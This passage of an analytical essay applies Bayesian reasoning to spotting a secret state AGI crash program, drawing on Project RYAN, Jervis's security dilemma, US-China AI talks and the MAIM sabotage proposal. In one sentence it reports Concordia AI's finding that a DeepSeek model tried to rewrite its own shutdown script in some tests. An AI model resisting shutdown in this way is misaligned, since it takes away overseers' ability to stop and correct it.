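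A rush for chips is slightly more likely in a commercial race than in a crash program. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) describes such a rush in November. The companies feared that Washington would restrict their remote use of advanced chips after a spy scandal.

Other signs show that the state is involved but not that it is in a hurry. Suppose an analyst starts with a 5 percent probability of a crash program, 60 percent for industrial policy and 35 percent for a commercial race. After seeing export limits on the best models, the analyst would cut the commercial race to 5 percent and raise industrial policy to 85 percent, but raise a crash program to only about 10 percent.

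### Counting one policy three times

In that example, the export limits have a likelihood ratio of about 2 against the two innocent explanations combined, and so do the travel approvals. An analyst who found three independent signs of this strength would multiply the starting odds by 2 three times:

1/19 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8/19

That is a probability of 8/27, or about 30 percent. The multiplication is valid only if seeing one sign would not change the chance of seeing the others once the analyst knew whether a crash program existed.

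Beijing's recent measures fail this test because the travel approvals, the export proposals and the stricter rules on foreign deals could all follow from a single decision to keep AI technology in China. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes several of them as steps toward that goal.

After such a decision, the second and third measures are likely with or without a crash program. If their chances are 90 percent with one and 85 percent without, each has a likelihood ratio of 1.06. Observing the first measure raises the probability of a crash program from 5 percent to 9.5 percent, and observing the other two as well raises it only to about 10.6 percent.

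By the table's ratings, rich companies are 20 times as likely to lose their chips to a user with no revenue under a crash program as under industrial policy. Seeing this happen would raise the probability of a crash program to about 51 percent, more than three weak signs would, even if the weak signs were independent.

Counting related signs separately is likely to be a main cause of false alarms, because a government that takes AI seriously will set off many weak signs at once. A longer list makes this error worse. Ten signs with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would raise the probability of a crash program from 5 percent to 75 percent if they were independent, but possibly to only 7 percent if they all came from one policy.

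When agencies divide their work among specialists, they can mistake one development for several. A chip specialist, a budget specialist and a translator may each report a new sign without realizing that one government decision explains all three. Several news reports can also come from a single source. In September, Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site, and a Ukrainian site both reported that executives' families needed travel approval, but both were repeating Bloomberg.

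Pherson Associates tells analysts to check whether their indicators are redundant. A simple way to do this is to group them by likely cause and count only the strongest one in each group. This can discard some real evidence, but it is much safer than multiplying together the evidence from every indicator.

### Signs that involve a sacrifice

A government promoting its AI industry wants companies to have chips, customers and foreign users. It has little reason to take these away unless it wants something else more. The signs that best distinguish a crash program are therefore sacrifices, such as depriving commercial services of chips, merging rival labs against their interest, or giving up exports and open releases.

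Chinese AI services were short of chips in late 2026. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba had warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans. It links the shortage to new American rules on chips and overseas data centers, not to a Chinese project taking the chips.

Beijing was also making the shortage worse. In November CNews, a Russian technology news site, reported that hundreds of thousands of Nvidia H200s were sitting unused in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them into mainland China. A government racing to AGI would want to use those chips. Keeping them out was a real sacrifice, but it probably benefited Chinese chipmakers, so an analyst who sees a sacrifice like this still has to find out what the government is getting in return.

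Chip approvals could help answer that question. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reported in July that officials planned to allow limited purchases, possibly fewer than 200,000 chips in total. Companies had to say how many they wanted and why. Officials could use this procedure to send most of the chips to one lab, so an analyst would learn more from the names of the approved buyers than from the total.

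So far, China's approvals of Nvidia chip purchases seem to serve commerce. According to The Information's *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba*, officials signaled that they might permit another Nvidia chip because companies were struggling to run their chatbots and agents. The managers of a crash program would be more likely to divert chips from chatbots.

In November the U.S. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report that calls open-weight distribution a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. If that is right, Beijing would lose influence abroad by giving up open releases, so ending them would be a stronger sign of a crash program than if the companies were only looking for customers.

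The October export proposals would give up much less than that. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reports that officials could restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or with certain world-leading abilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is larger than that. But foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The proposals also exempt technology that companies have already made public.

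China's draft additions to its export controls cover solar panels and cell therapy as well as AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists 23 additions for AI, 12 for solar power and 5 for biomedicine. Few would take the solar items as evidence of a crash program, and their inclusion suggests that the AI items may also be ordinary technology protection. The United States imposed its own limits in June, when it asked Anthropic to keep foreigners from using two of its most powerful models. It later lifted those limits.

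A developer may also keep a model closed for safety reasons. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that on 3 December DeepSeek published a policy requiring separate approval before it releases a model's weights. About a week earlier, the safety organization Concordia AI had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without the provider's filters and 12 percent with them. If DeepSeek now keeps a model closed, it may simply think the model is dangerous. It would be more alarming if the government stopped a release that DeepSeek had approved.

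### Signs against a crash program

A list that contains only alarming signs can push the estimate in only one direction, so analysts should also write down what they would not expect to see during a crash program:

- *Usable chips stand idle.* The H200s in Hong Kong are the best current example. They count for less if the leaders have a long timeline.
- *New rivals enter the field.* The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three big companies from other parts of the technology industry starting to build their own language models. Each will compete for researchers and chips that a crash program would want in one place.
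- *Officials leave computing power uncoordinated.* Amanda Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, reports that some less advanced data centers were underused because of incompatible software and poor scheduling, while companies were short of advanced chips. This is weaker evidence, because a crash program might have little use for the older chips.

These signs can be put through the same arithmetic. Starting again from 5, 60 and 35 percent, the table's ratings give this result for China:

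| Evidence added | Probability of a crash program |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 5% |
| All five observed signs, counted separately | 16% |
| The same signs, with travel and export limits counted once | 11% |
| None of the eight stronger signs observed | 7% |
| Hundreds of thousands of H200s left idle | 2% |

The fourth row assumes that outsiders would by now have seen at least one of the stronger signs in 50 percent of crash programs and 10 percent of other cases. The eight absences count as one piece of evidence because a state that hid one sign well would probably hide the others too. The last row assumes that a state would leave so many chips idle in 10 percent of crash programs and 30 percent of other cases.

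The final 2 percent is only as good as these guesses. An analyst who started at 20 percent would end at about 10. But the steps show that the method of counting matters as much as the evidence, since the estimate falls by almost a third between the second and third rows without any new facts.

### Testing the list on electric cars and chips

Analysts can check a warning list by applying it to a state effort they know was not a crash program. China's electric-car drive is a good test because the government supported it heavily for more than a decade and it produced a large commercial industry.

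It ticks four of the thirteen boxes, after replacing AI models and chips with cars and batteries:

- State funds invested in many carmakers and battery companies.
- Xi said in 2014 that China had to develop new-energy vehicles to become a strong car-making country.
- Companies rushed to buy lithium in 2021 and 2022.
- In July 2025 Beijing restricted exports of some battery technology.

AI shows the same four signs as electric cars, plus the travel approvals, so an analyst who only counted signs would find AI just slightly more suspicious. The car industry shows none of the eight stronger signs. Local governments backed competing companies, dozens of brands fought price wars, and Beijing let Tesla own its Shanghai factory outright. The list passes the test only if analysts weigh the signs instead of counting them.

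Semiconductors are a harder test. Chan considers the chip effort a real crash program, so it can be used to check whether the list mistakes a different crash program for an AGI program, but not how the list treats ordinary industrial policy. Semiconductors meet the same five indicators as AI. The travel rules cover some chip executives, the export draft covers some chip designs, Huawei has stockpiled foreign parts, the Big Fund has invested in many chip companies, and the Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures". Semiconductors would meet a sixth indicator if Huawei's coordination involves moving engineers out of rival companies.

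Some of the stronger signs would therefore be evidence of a crash program without showing that its goal was AGI. To identify the goal, analysts would need to know what the researchers worked on. A closed institute full of optics and lithography engineers is probably trying to make chips, while one full of people who train large language models would be much more worrying.

### When industrial policy changes into something else

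Pherson Associates' grid requires mutually exclusive scenarios, but a government can move from one scenario to another. A crash program may begin with offices and powers that officials first created to support an industry.

Beijing already has several powers it could use this way, including approval over chip purchases and foreign travel. The October proposals would give it more control over exports. At the meetings Reuters reported in July, officials discussed limiting who may fund AI startups and treating leaks of AI technology as national security offenses. In the Straits Times opinion column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing isn't shutting off open models now but is making clear that it can.

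Graham Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi's July speech encouraged open source but also called for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster thinks China has yet to choose a balance between the two. In May, Chinese legal experts had suggested a tiered system that would leave basic open-source tools almost unrestricted and keep the most sensitive models from public release. Under such a system, the best models could gradually stop being released publicly without anyone ordering a race to AGI.

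Signs that already appear under industrial policy, such as state funds and travel approvals, are little help in spotting a shift to a crash program, because they could look exactly the same the month after it began. A better sign is a change in how officials use existing powers. For example, chip approvals might suddenly favor one lab, or funding rules might force private investors out of it.

Analysts also need to update their starting estimate as time passes. If a state with an ordinary industrial policy has a 3 percent chance each year of switching to a crash program, it has about a 14 percent chance of doing so within five years. An estimate made in 2026 and left unchanged would be badly out of date by 2031, even if nobody had seen a new sign.

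### Choosing an alarm threshold

The probability at which analysts should raise an alarm depends on what each kind of error would cost. If F is the harm from a false alarm and M is the harm that a timely warning would prevent, they should warn when the probability is higher than:

F / (F + M)

M includes only the harm that a warning could prevent. It is smaller than the total harm a rival's program might do, because a warning may come too late or officials may have no good response. If a warning could prevent nothing, M would be zero and there would be no reason to risk a false alarm.

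A single threshold would be a mistake, because officials can respond in ways that differ greatly in cost. These figures are illustrative:

| Response | Harm from a miss compared with a false alarm | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Order more satellite images and translations | 99 times as great | 1% |
| Warn senior officials that a program may exist | 9 times as great | 10% |
| Start a large rival program | About equal | 50% |

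With the estimate for China at 2 percent, analysts should keep collecting evidence but should not warn senior officials. If they had stopped after counting the five observed signs separately, their 16 percent estimate would have triggered a warning. Correcting for double counting lowers the estimate only to 11 percent, which is still just above the warning threshold. Considering the missing signs and the idle chips brings it down to 2 percent.

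Low thresholds work well when someone can check an alert quietly and with little effort, as scientists did with the false alerts before the first Soviet atomic test. Checking an AGI alert would take longer and might never give a clear answer.

The risk of a false alarm also grows with repeated reviews. If analysts review the list every three months, and each review has an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one within five years is about 64 percent. Officials who have heard one false alarm may ignore the next warning, so a threshold that seems high enough for a single review may be too low for a permanent watch.

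Analysts should set the thresholds before the evidence arrives, since people who already suspect a program will be tempted to lower them. Pherson Associates' slides give a simple example, a chart of foreign currency reserves with a warning line. Reserves are easy to measure in dollars, but the threshold for a crash AGI program would have to be a probability, and an analyst who wanted to cross it could do so by changing a few ratings. This would be harder if a second team rated the signs without knowing the threshold.

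## How mutual surveillance can drive a race

Collecting more evidence in response to a weak warning can alarm the rival, although its threshold in the last example was only 1 percent because it looks easy and harmless. The rival may notice the extra spying and tighten its secrecy, which analysts may then take as a sign of a crash program. Two states could keep alarming each other this way even if neither had such a program. This is a form of *security dilemma*, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind.

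### Jervis's two conditions

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the severity of a security dilemma depends on whether a state can tell its rival's defensive steps from offensive ones, and on whether attack or defense has the advantage. An army can't invade with a border fort, for example, but it can use tanks for either defense or attack. When attack has the advantage, a state may expect to win by moving first, which gives it more reason to hurry.

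| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive and offensive steps look alike | Most dangerous: even a state that only wants safety has to arm as if to attack | States still alarm each other, but can make themselves safe more easily |
| They look different | A state can see that a rival is preparing to attack, but still has to respond | Safest |

AI does badly on the first condition. The owner of a large cluster could use it to sell chatbot services, help the army protect its networks or try to build AGI, and the building would look the same from outside. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors could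 tell them apart only by looking into a state's military and commercial secrets.

The second condition is harder to judge. "The Free World Must Prevail", part of the American essay *Situational Awareness*, predicts that superintelligence will give its owner "a decisive military advantage". If so, attack has the advantage and AI belongs in the most dangerous box. James Fearon disagrees in the RAND collection. He thinks AGI is unlikely to let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a single strike. He argues that nobody could test such a complicated attack in advance, and that the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep key systems off computer networks.

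Fearon's argument is stronger for states with large nuclear forces, but they may race even if he is right. Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not those beliefs are correct. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage would feel the same pressure to hurry, and alarming intelligence reports could help create that expectation.

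### Project RYAN

The KGB's list of signs of a Western nuclear attack is the best-known case of an indicator list that may have increased fear. Soviet leaders announced the project behind the list, RYAN, at a KGB conference in May 1981 and claimed there that the United States was actively preparing for nuclear war. In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent its London station 20 tasks, including checking blood banks' supplies and watching the heads of churches and banks.

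The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) survives in a copy from the East German secret police, the Stasi. It lists political, military, intelligence, civil defense and economic signs. They include the "arrival of former US Presidents in Washington", "a large number of vehicles used by official people" parked at the White House and, among the economic signs, "mass slaughter of livestock and storage of meat for a long period".

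Historians usually say the catalogue has 292 indicators. In *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, Bernd Schaefer gives that total for the 1984 version, while Nate Jones dates that total to May 1986. The later date fits better because the 1984 text has only about 250 numbered items.

Many of the signs had innocent causes, and some came from imagining how the Soviet bloc itself would prepare for war. Benjamin Fischer gives the stockpiling of oil and the slaughter of cattle as examples. The KGB also had good information about NATO's crisis management system, which the alliance had designed to warn of a Soviet attack. Soviet and East German officers were not reassured, because they thought NATO could use the same system to prepare an attack of its own, which is an example of Jervis's first condition.

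Soviet spying could itself have triggered some of the signs in the catalogue, including closer monitoring of Soviet citizens, expulsions of Soviet staff and new travel restrictions on Soviet representatives. Western governments would take all of these steps if they noticed more Soviet spies, so KGB officers who worked harder on RYAN risked producing the evidence they were looking for.

The reporting rules made matters worse. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British, said that stations were "required to report alarming information" even if their officers didn't believe it. Headquarters then became alarmed and asked for more. Vadim Bakatin, the last head of the KGB, recalled, however, that many reports simply said that some country was not about to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union. Fischer found no indication that the KGB or the Stasi had ranked the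 signs or weighted them numerically.

Rules like these weaken the evidence without making it look weaker. Suppose that officers watching for a crash AGI program use their own judgment about what to report, and would send an alarming report in 90 percent of cases with a program and 10 percent of cases without one. A report would then raise the probability of a program from 5 percent to about 32 percent. If headquarters ordered them to pass on every rumor, they might send an alarming report in 99 percent of cases with a program and 66 percent of cases without one, and a report would raise the probability only to about 7 percent. An analyst who didn't allow for the order would still arrive at 32 percent.

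### The dispute over 1983

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staff rehearsed the move from conventional to nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Some historians believe that Soviet leaders, already frightened by RYAN's reports, thought the exercise might be cover for a real attack. Their main source, Gordievsky, said that on 8 or 9 November Moscow telegraphed its stations about an alert at American bases and suggested that the countdown to a first strike might have begun. In 1990 the American president's intelligence advisory board called RYAN a major factor in how Soviet officials saw the exercise.

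*The 1983 War Scare* (Jones 2013) presents other evidence that the fear was real. In June 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, warned the American envoy Averell Harriman four times about nuclear war through miscalculation, though fearing an accidental war is different from expecting a planned attack. A Czechoslovak intelligence officer reported that KGB colleagues were obsessed with the parallel to 1941, when Germany invaded the Soviet Union by surprise. An article in the CIA's classified journal concluded that Soviet fears, "while exaggerated, were scarcely insane".

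Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that no near-war occurred and that RYAN could not have caused one. A month before the Able Archer exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the Stasi that the "central and fundamental decisions" about RYAN were still to come. RYAN was mainly research into using computers to analyze intelligence. Some Soviet forces raised their alert level but lowered it on 9 November, just as the exercise reached the simulated use of nuclear weapons. The Politburo's next meeting, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic matters. Colom Piella (2024) likewise finds in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?* that RYAN did not begin operating until 1984 and had no causal link to Able Archer.

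Miles has the better case against a near-war, because nobody has found Gordievsky's telegram and the Soviet leadership didn't behave as if it expected an attack. The claim that RYAN wasn't operating needs qualifying, because the London station had its instructions by February 1983 and officers could send in alarming reports long before the computer system worked. Miles relies partly on Soviet officials who said they had never heard of Able Archer. Jones replies that Soviet analysts knew it as part of a larger exercise, Autumn Forge, so the officials' not recognizing the name proves little. Most of the relevant Soviet archives are still closed.

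RYAN is therefore good evidence that an indicator list can generate alarming reports, but poor evidence that such reports bring leaders close to war. It also shows that a watch can continue long after it has lost its purpose. In September 1987, the KGB included news about the elimination of nuclear missiles in a report on signs of a "sudden nuclear missile attack", and the project did not end until late 1991.

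### The United States as seen from Beijing

A Chinese analyst could find plenty of apparent signs of an American crash program.

| American action | What it resembles | Why it is weaker than it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | An order with a deadline and a chain of command | The stated goal is faster scientific discovery |
| "Super Intelligence Force", October 2026 | A special commission for superintelligence | Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general |
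| Calls for a national AGI project | Official mobilization | Many come from advisers and private writers |
| Limits on foreigners' use of two Anthropic models, June 2026 | State secrecy | Washington later lifted them |
| AI data centers with their own gas turbines | A rush for power at any cost | Private companies are building them for customers |

The Genesis Mission would probably worry the analyst most. In his order, President Trump compared the effort to the Manhattan Project, put the Energy Department in charge and gave it 270 days to demonstrate a working AI platform for science. The order has the deadline and chain of command expected of a crash program, so the analyst would have to read closely to see that AGI is not the stated goal.

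The Super Intelligence Force has a more misleading name. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that Trump adopted "super intelligence" because he dislikes the word "AI". But the Washington Examiner reported in October 2026 that he had put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the task force. Together, the name and the appointment suggest a secret program to build superintelligence. American analysts face much the same problem with the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng*.

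Fear of Chinese spying is also an argument for an American program. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) calls the leading American labs "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" and discusses how a national project might protect itself from spies. Staff on such a project would face tighter rules. Americans with security clearances already have to report their foreign travel, so more classified work at the labs would begin to meet the warning-list indicator for travel controls.

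Three of the thirteen signs on the list for China clearly apply to the United States: companies are rushing to buy chips, officials have used mobilization phrases, and officials for a time limited foreign access to the best models. An analyst who started with a 5 percent probability of a crash program and treated the three signs as independent would reach about 8 percent if the only alternative considered was industrial policy, but about 54 percent if it was a commercial race. The second figure is higher because governments seldom limit exports when companies are simply competing. An analyst in Beijing who believed that Washington normally leaves AI to the market could therefore mistake ordinary government involvement for a crash program. Forced mergers and transfers of researchers between rival labs would be much better evidence, but neither is publicly known to have happened.

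Public Chinese reactions have focused on other things. In September 2026, CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reported a mild response from the foreign ministry, which said it "attaches importance" to the new term. The commerce ministry was much angrier that month about remarks by Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director. Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026) reported that Ellis had called Chinese companies in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology legitimate targets for espionage, and that the ministry threatened to respond under the Counter-Espionage Law. Official statements like these don't show what Chinese intelligence analysts privately believe.

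If Beijing responds by further restricting its researchers, American analysts will see another apparent sign of a crash program. They should then record Ellis's remarks next to the new restrictions in their indications chronology.

### When spying reassures

Surveillance can also calm fears by disproving rumors. American satellites ended fears of a missile gap, and Miles shows that spying reassured Moscow in 1983. Rainer Rupp, a Stasi agent at NATO headquarters, reported no sign that the alliance was preparing for war. Soviet officers also listened to the hourly test signal on the network NATO would use to release nuclear weapons, and believed they would recognize a real order. In their first agreements limiting long-range nuclear missiles and missile defenses, in 1972, the two superpowers promised not to interfere with the satellites each used to check on the other.

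Those methods worked because the question was specific. An analyst can count missiles in a photograph and tell a release order from a test signal. For AI, the main question is who is using the chips, which satellites can't show.

The staff lists and chip schedules that could settle this are inside the labs. But a spy who can read them might also be able to copy the model. A lab that discovered the spy could not tell whether the foreign government wanted reassurance or the lab's technology, so Jervis's first condition applies to the spying as well. If that government also favored deterrence by sabotage, as proposed in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the lab would have even more reason to hide its work.

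### Agreed transparency and the 2026 talks

Governments could avoid part of this problem by agreeing on what to show each other. Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognizable, for example through special hardware or watermarks that outsiders could verify. This might work for weapons that a state is willing to display, but it would do much less to reveal a secret AGI program, whose managers could use civilian chips and leave out the watermark.

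Transparency could also make a race worse by showing the weaker side how far behind it is. In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that uncertainty is the greater danger, and that a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies that speed leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety. A government could disclose who controls AI rather than how capable it is, and get some of the benefit Kreps wants without speeding up. If American labs published the share of their computing power reserved for the government, a Chinese analyst could look for a sudden increase without learning how to build a better model.

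The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, mainly about accidents, and agreed to a new round of talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials valued such talks for what they could reveal about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Such information could reassure Washington, but Chinese officials may say less if they suspect that the talks are a way to gather intelligence.

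*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the first meeting took place by late September, while Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails. Xi's visit to Washington that week ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

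Each government was to use the channel to promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A warning about a malfunctioning model could prevent one kind of misunderstanding, but neither side would learn from it whether the other had started a crash program.

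The dialogue would help more with that question if officials could use it to ask about particular signs, such as why a group of researchers had stopped publishing. A simple denial would be nearly worthless, because a government with a secret program would deny it too. A useful answer would include details the other side could check, such as where the researchers now work and anything they have published since.

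## What level of warning would justify sabotage or attack

A government that can't check a rival's answers may consider stopping the suspected program by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known proposal of this kind, *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

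Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, and that a state that lost control of it could destroy them all. They expect that rivals would sabotage any project that looked like a bid for AI dominance, without waiting to find out which would happen, and that fear of sabotage would discourage states from starting one. They offer this both as a forecast of what states will do anyway and as a policy to make that behavior safer. The forecast could be right even if the policy is bad, because states might well sabotage each other's projects without making anyone safer.

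The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) imitates Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Under MAIM, however, a state threatens to disable a rival's AI project before the project succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program.

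A state would escalate in steps, beginning with covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centers, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating gradually gives the other side a chance to back down. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to discuss their red lines, accept inspections and build data centers far from cities.

All this depends on seeing a rival's bid in time. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to learn to tell destabilizing projects from acceptable uses of AI, so that nobody attacks a data center that only runs chatbots. An indicator list is meant to solve much the same problem, but under MAIM, misjudging a project could start a war.

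### What would trigger an attack

The original paper left the threshold largely open. Hendrycks and Khoja have since set their main red line at an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors instead of just helping human researchers. They reject "AGI" as a threshold because the term is too vague for a rival to know what to avoid.

A red line defines what a rival must not do, but not what analysts would see if the rival did it. A lab where AI systems do 90 percent of the research could have the same buildings, power lines and staff as one where they do all of it. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* calls this a "salami slicing" problem: if a state approaches superintelligence in small steps, no single step justifies an attack.

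Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line can deter without being precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because everyone would notice if the power grid went down, and the only doubt would be about the American response. The two governments could also disagree about whether a lab had been automated.

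### Too gradual or too fast

In *Refining MAIM*, one of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's signed opinion pieces, David Abecassis objects that a state that waits for fully automated research is reacting as late as possible. He also warns that an intelligence recursion might move too quickly for a rival to detect it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja take this to mean that the recursion would take days or weeks, and reply that most projections give months to years.

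In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr thinks superintelligence will come through many small advances, and sooner in some fields than in others. No single moment would then give one country total dominance or its rival a clear reason to strike.

Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that MAIM therefore works only if AI improves at a moderate speed. If progress is too fast, the rival notices too late, and if it is too slow, the leader never gets far enough ahead to be worth attacking. Delaney thinks moderate progress is likely and would give China time to react. Nobody can yet know whether that is right, but even several months is short compared with the almost four years by which American analysts misjudged the date of the first Soviet bomb.

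Jason Ross Arnold describes both a false alarm and a missed warning in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a rush to superintelligence, and prompt an unnecessary attack. They might also miss a new model design that needed few chips.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could use the threat of attack to demand them. MIRI finds this circular, since a state would need the inspections to know when to make the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja rightly say that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, but a policy of attacking on suspicion also gives each side a new reason to hide its work, which worsens the security dilemma. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds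 that labs would need security strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to watch the work and interfere with it.

### Whether an attack would work

Sabotage might only slow a program down. MIRI's essay reports that in tabletop exercises the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides continued more slowly. Mazarr, summarizing a 2025 critique he wrote with Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Distributed training would add more targets.

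Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also question whether the threat would deter anyone, since a state would lose its program whether it gave in or refused and was attacked, and so might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still force a determined rival to spend heavily on protection, and that a rival that ignored repeated warnings would have revealed its intentions. Their reply is a reasonable argument that MAIM would slow a race, but a much weaker argument that it would prevent one.

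*Against racing to AGI* (2025) favors deterrence but concedes that it would become dangerously unstable if labs were protected against every form of sabotage short of missile strikes, because those strikes would then be the only threat left.

Then there is the risk of nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear review of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide they would rather live with American superintelligence than run that risk. They might not want to attack in any case. Mueller suggests in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues that China could let the Americans reach AGI first and then try to make better use of it. (He also points out that a state that already had AGI might attack to keep its lead.)

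Delaney has put numbers on the whole chain, taking the United States as the leader:

- a 70 percent chance that China expects American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless
- if so, a 60 percent chance that China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months
- if so, a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down

These probabilities multiply to about 25 percent. They are one researcher's guesses, but they let readers see where people disagree. Someone who thinks Washington would almost certainly retaliate can lower the last figure to 10 percent, which reduces the result to about 4 percent.

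Norms against attacking data centers may be shifting. Wildeford and Delaney thought governments regarded missile attacks on data centers as unacceptable, and Hendrycks and Khoja expected that view to change. In March 2026, Iran sent drones against Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which The Intercept (2026) calls the first deliberate attack on private data centers in military history. But Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun, against sites in countries without nuclear weapons, so the attack is weak evidence of whether a government would start a war with a nuclear power over AI.

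Work from 2026 gives some support to MAIM as a forecast and less as a policy. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a game between the United States and China. When they play once, each side does best by sabotaging the other, though both would grow faster if they cooperated. Adding the option of a preemptive strike makes the game less stable.

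Others would rather make attacks pointless. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defenses against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr proposes similar measures, along with formal promises by Washington and Beijing not to attack each other's AI programs. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a heavily protected, secretive race would cause panic. But a country that could survive a rival's success would lose less by failing to detect it, so its leaders could wait for better evidence before attacking.

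### Four possible thresholds

The ratings here are rough judgments based on the evidence for each sign.

| Threshold | False alarms | Lead time | Can outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user's chips pass a set total | Very common | Months to years | Often for large sites, seldom for small or scattered ones |
| The state takes over leading labs | Occasional | Probably a year or more | Usually, unless the program stays inside a private company |
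| AI systems fully automate AI research | Rare if confirmed, common if guessed from outside | Days to years | Only with access to the lab |
| A model passes a dangerous-capability test | Rare about the ability, common about who ordered the model | Little or none | Only if they can use the model |

A chip total is the easiest threshold to write down. MIRI's essay proposes red lines at this early stage, on advanced chip production or the concentration of computing power. These would work much better under an agreement than without one. If governments had banned clusters above a certain size, the cluster would be the violation, and analysts would not have to guess what it was for. Without such a ban, a threshold of 50,000 chips could make the food delivery company Meituan a target.

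A lab takeover gives fewer false alarms, but it isn't strong enough evidence to justify an attack. According to the earlier warning table, a forced merger of leading labs is about ten times as likely under a crash program as under industrial policy. Seeing one would raise the estimated probability that China is running a crash program from 2 percent to about 17 percent. That is enough to warn senior officials and ask Beijing for an explanation.

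*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives the example of a capability threshold, crossed when a model reaches some advanced level of hacking ability. Outsiders could not test a secret model for this, and any model they did test would already exist. Participants at an event described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) also thought benchmarks were a poor guide to strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether a system could automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods or change military outcomes. Those questions are better, but outsiders would find them even harder to answer.

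The signs that outsiders can see early are too common to justify force, and the most telling ones are mostly hidden inside the labs. No proposed threshold is at once early, reliable and easy to verify.

### How sure leaders would need to be
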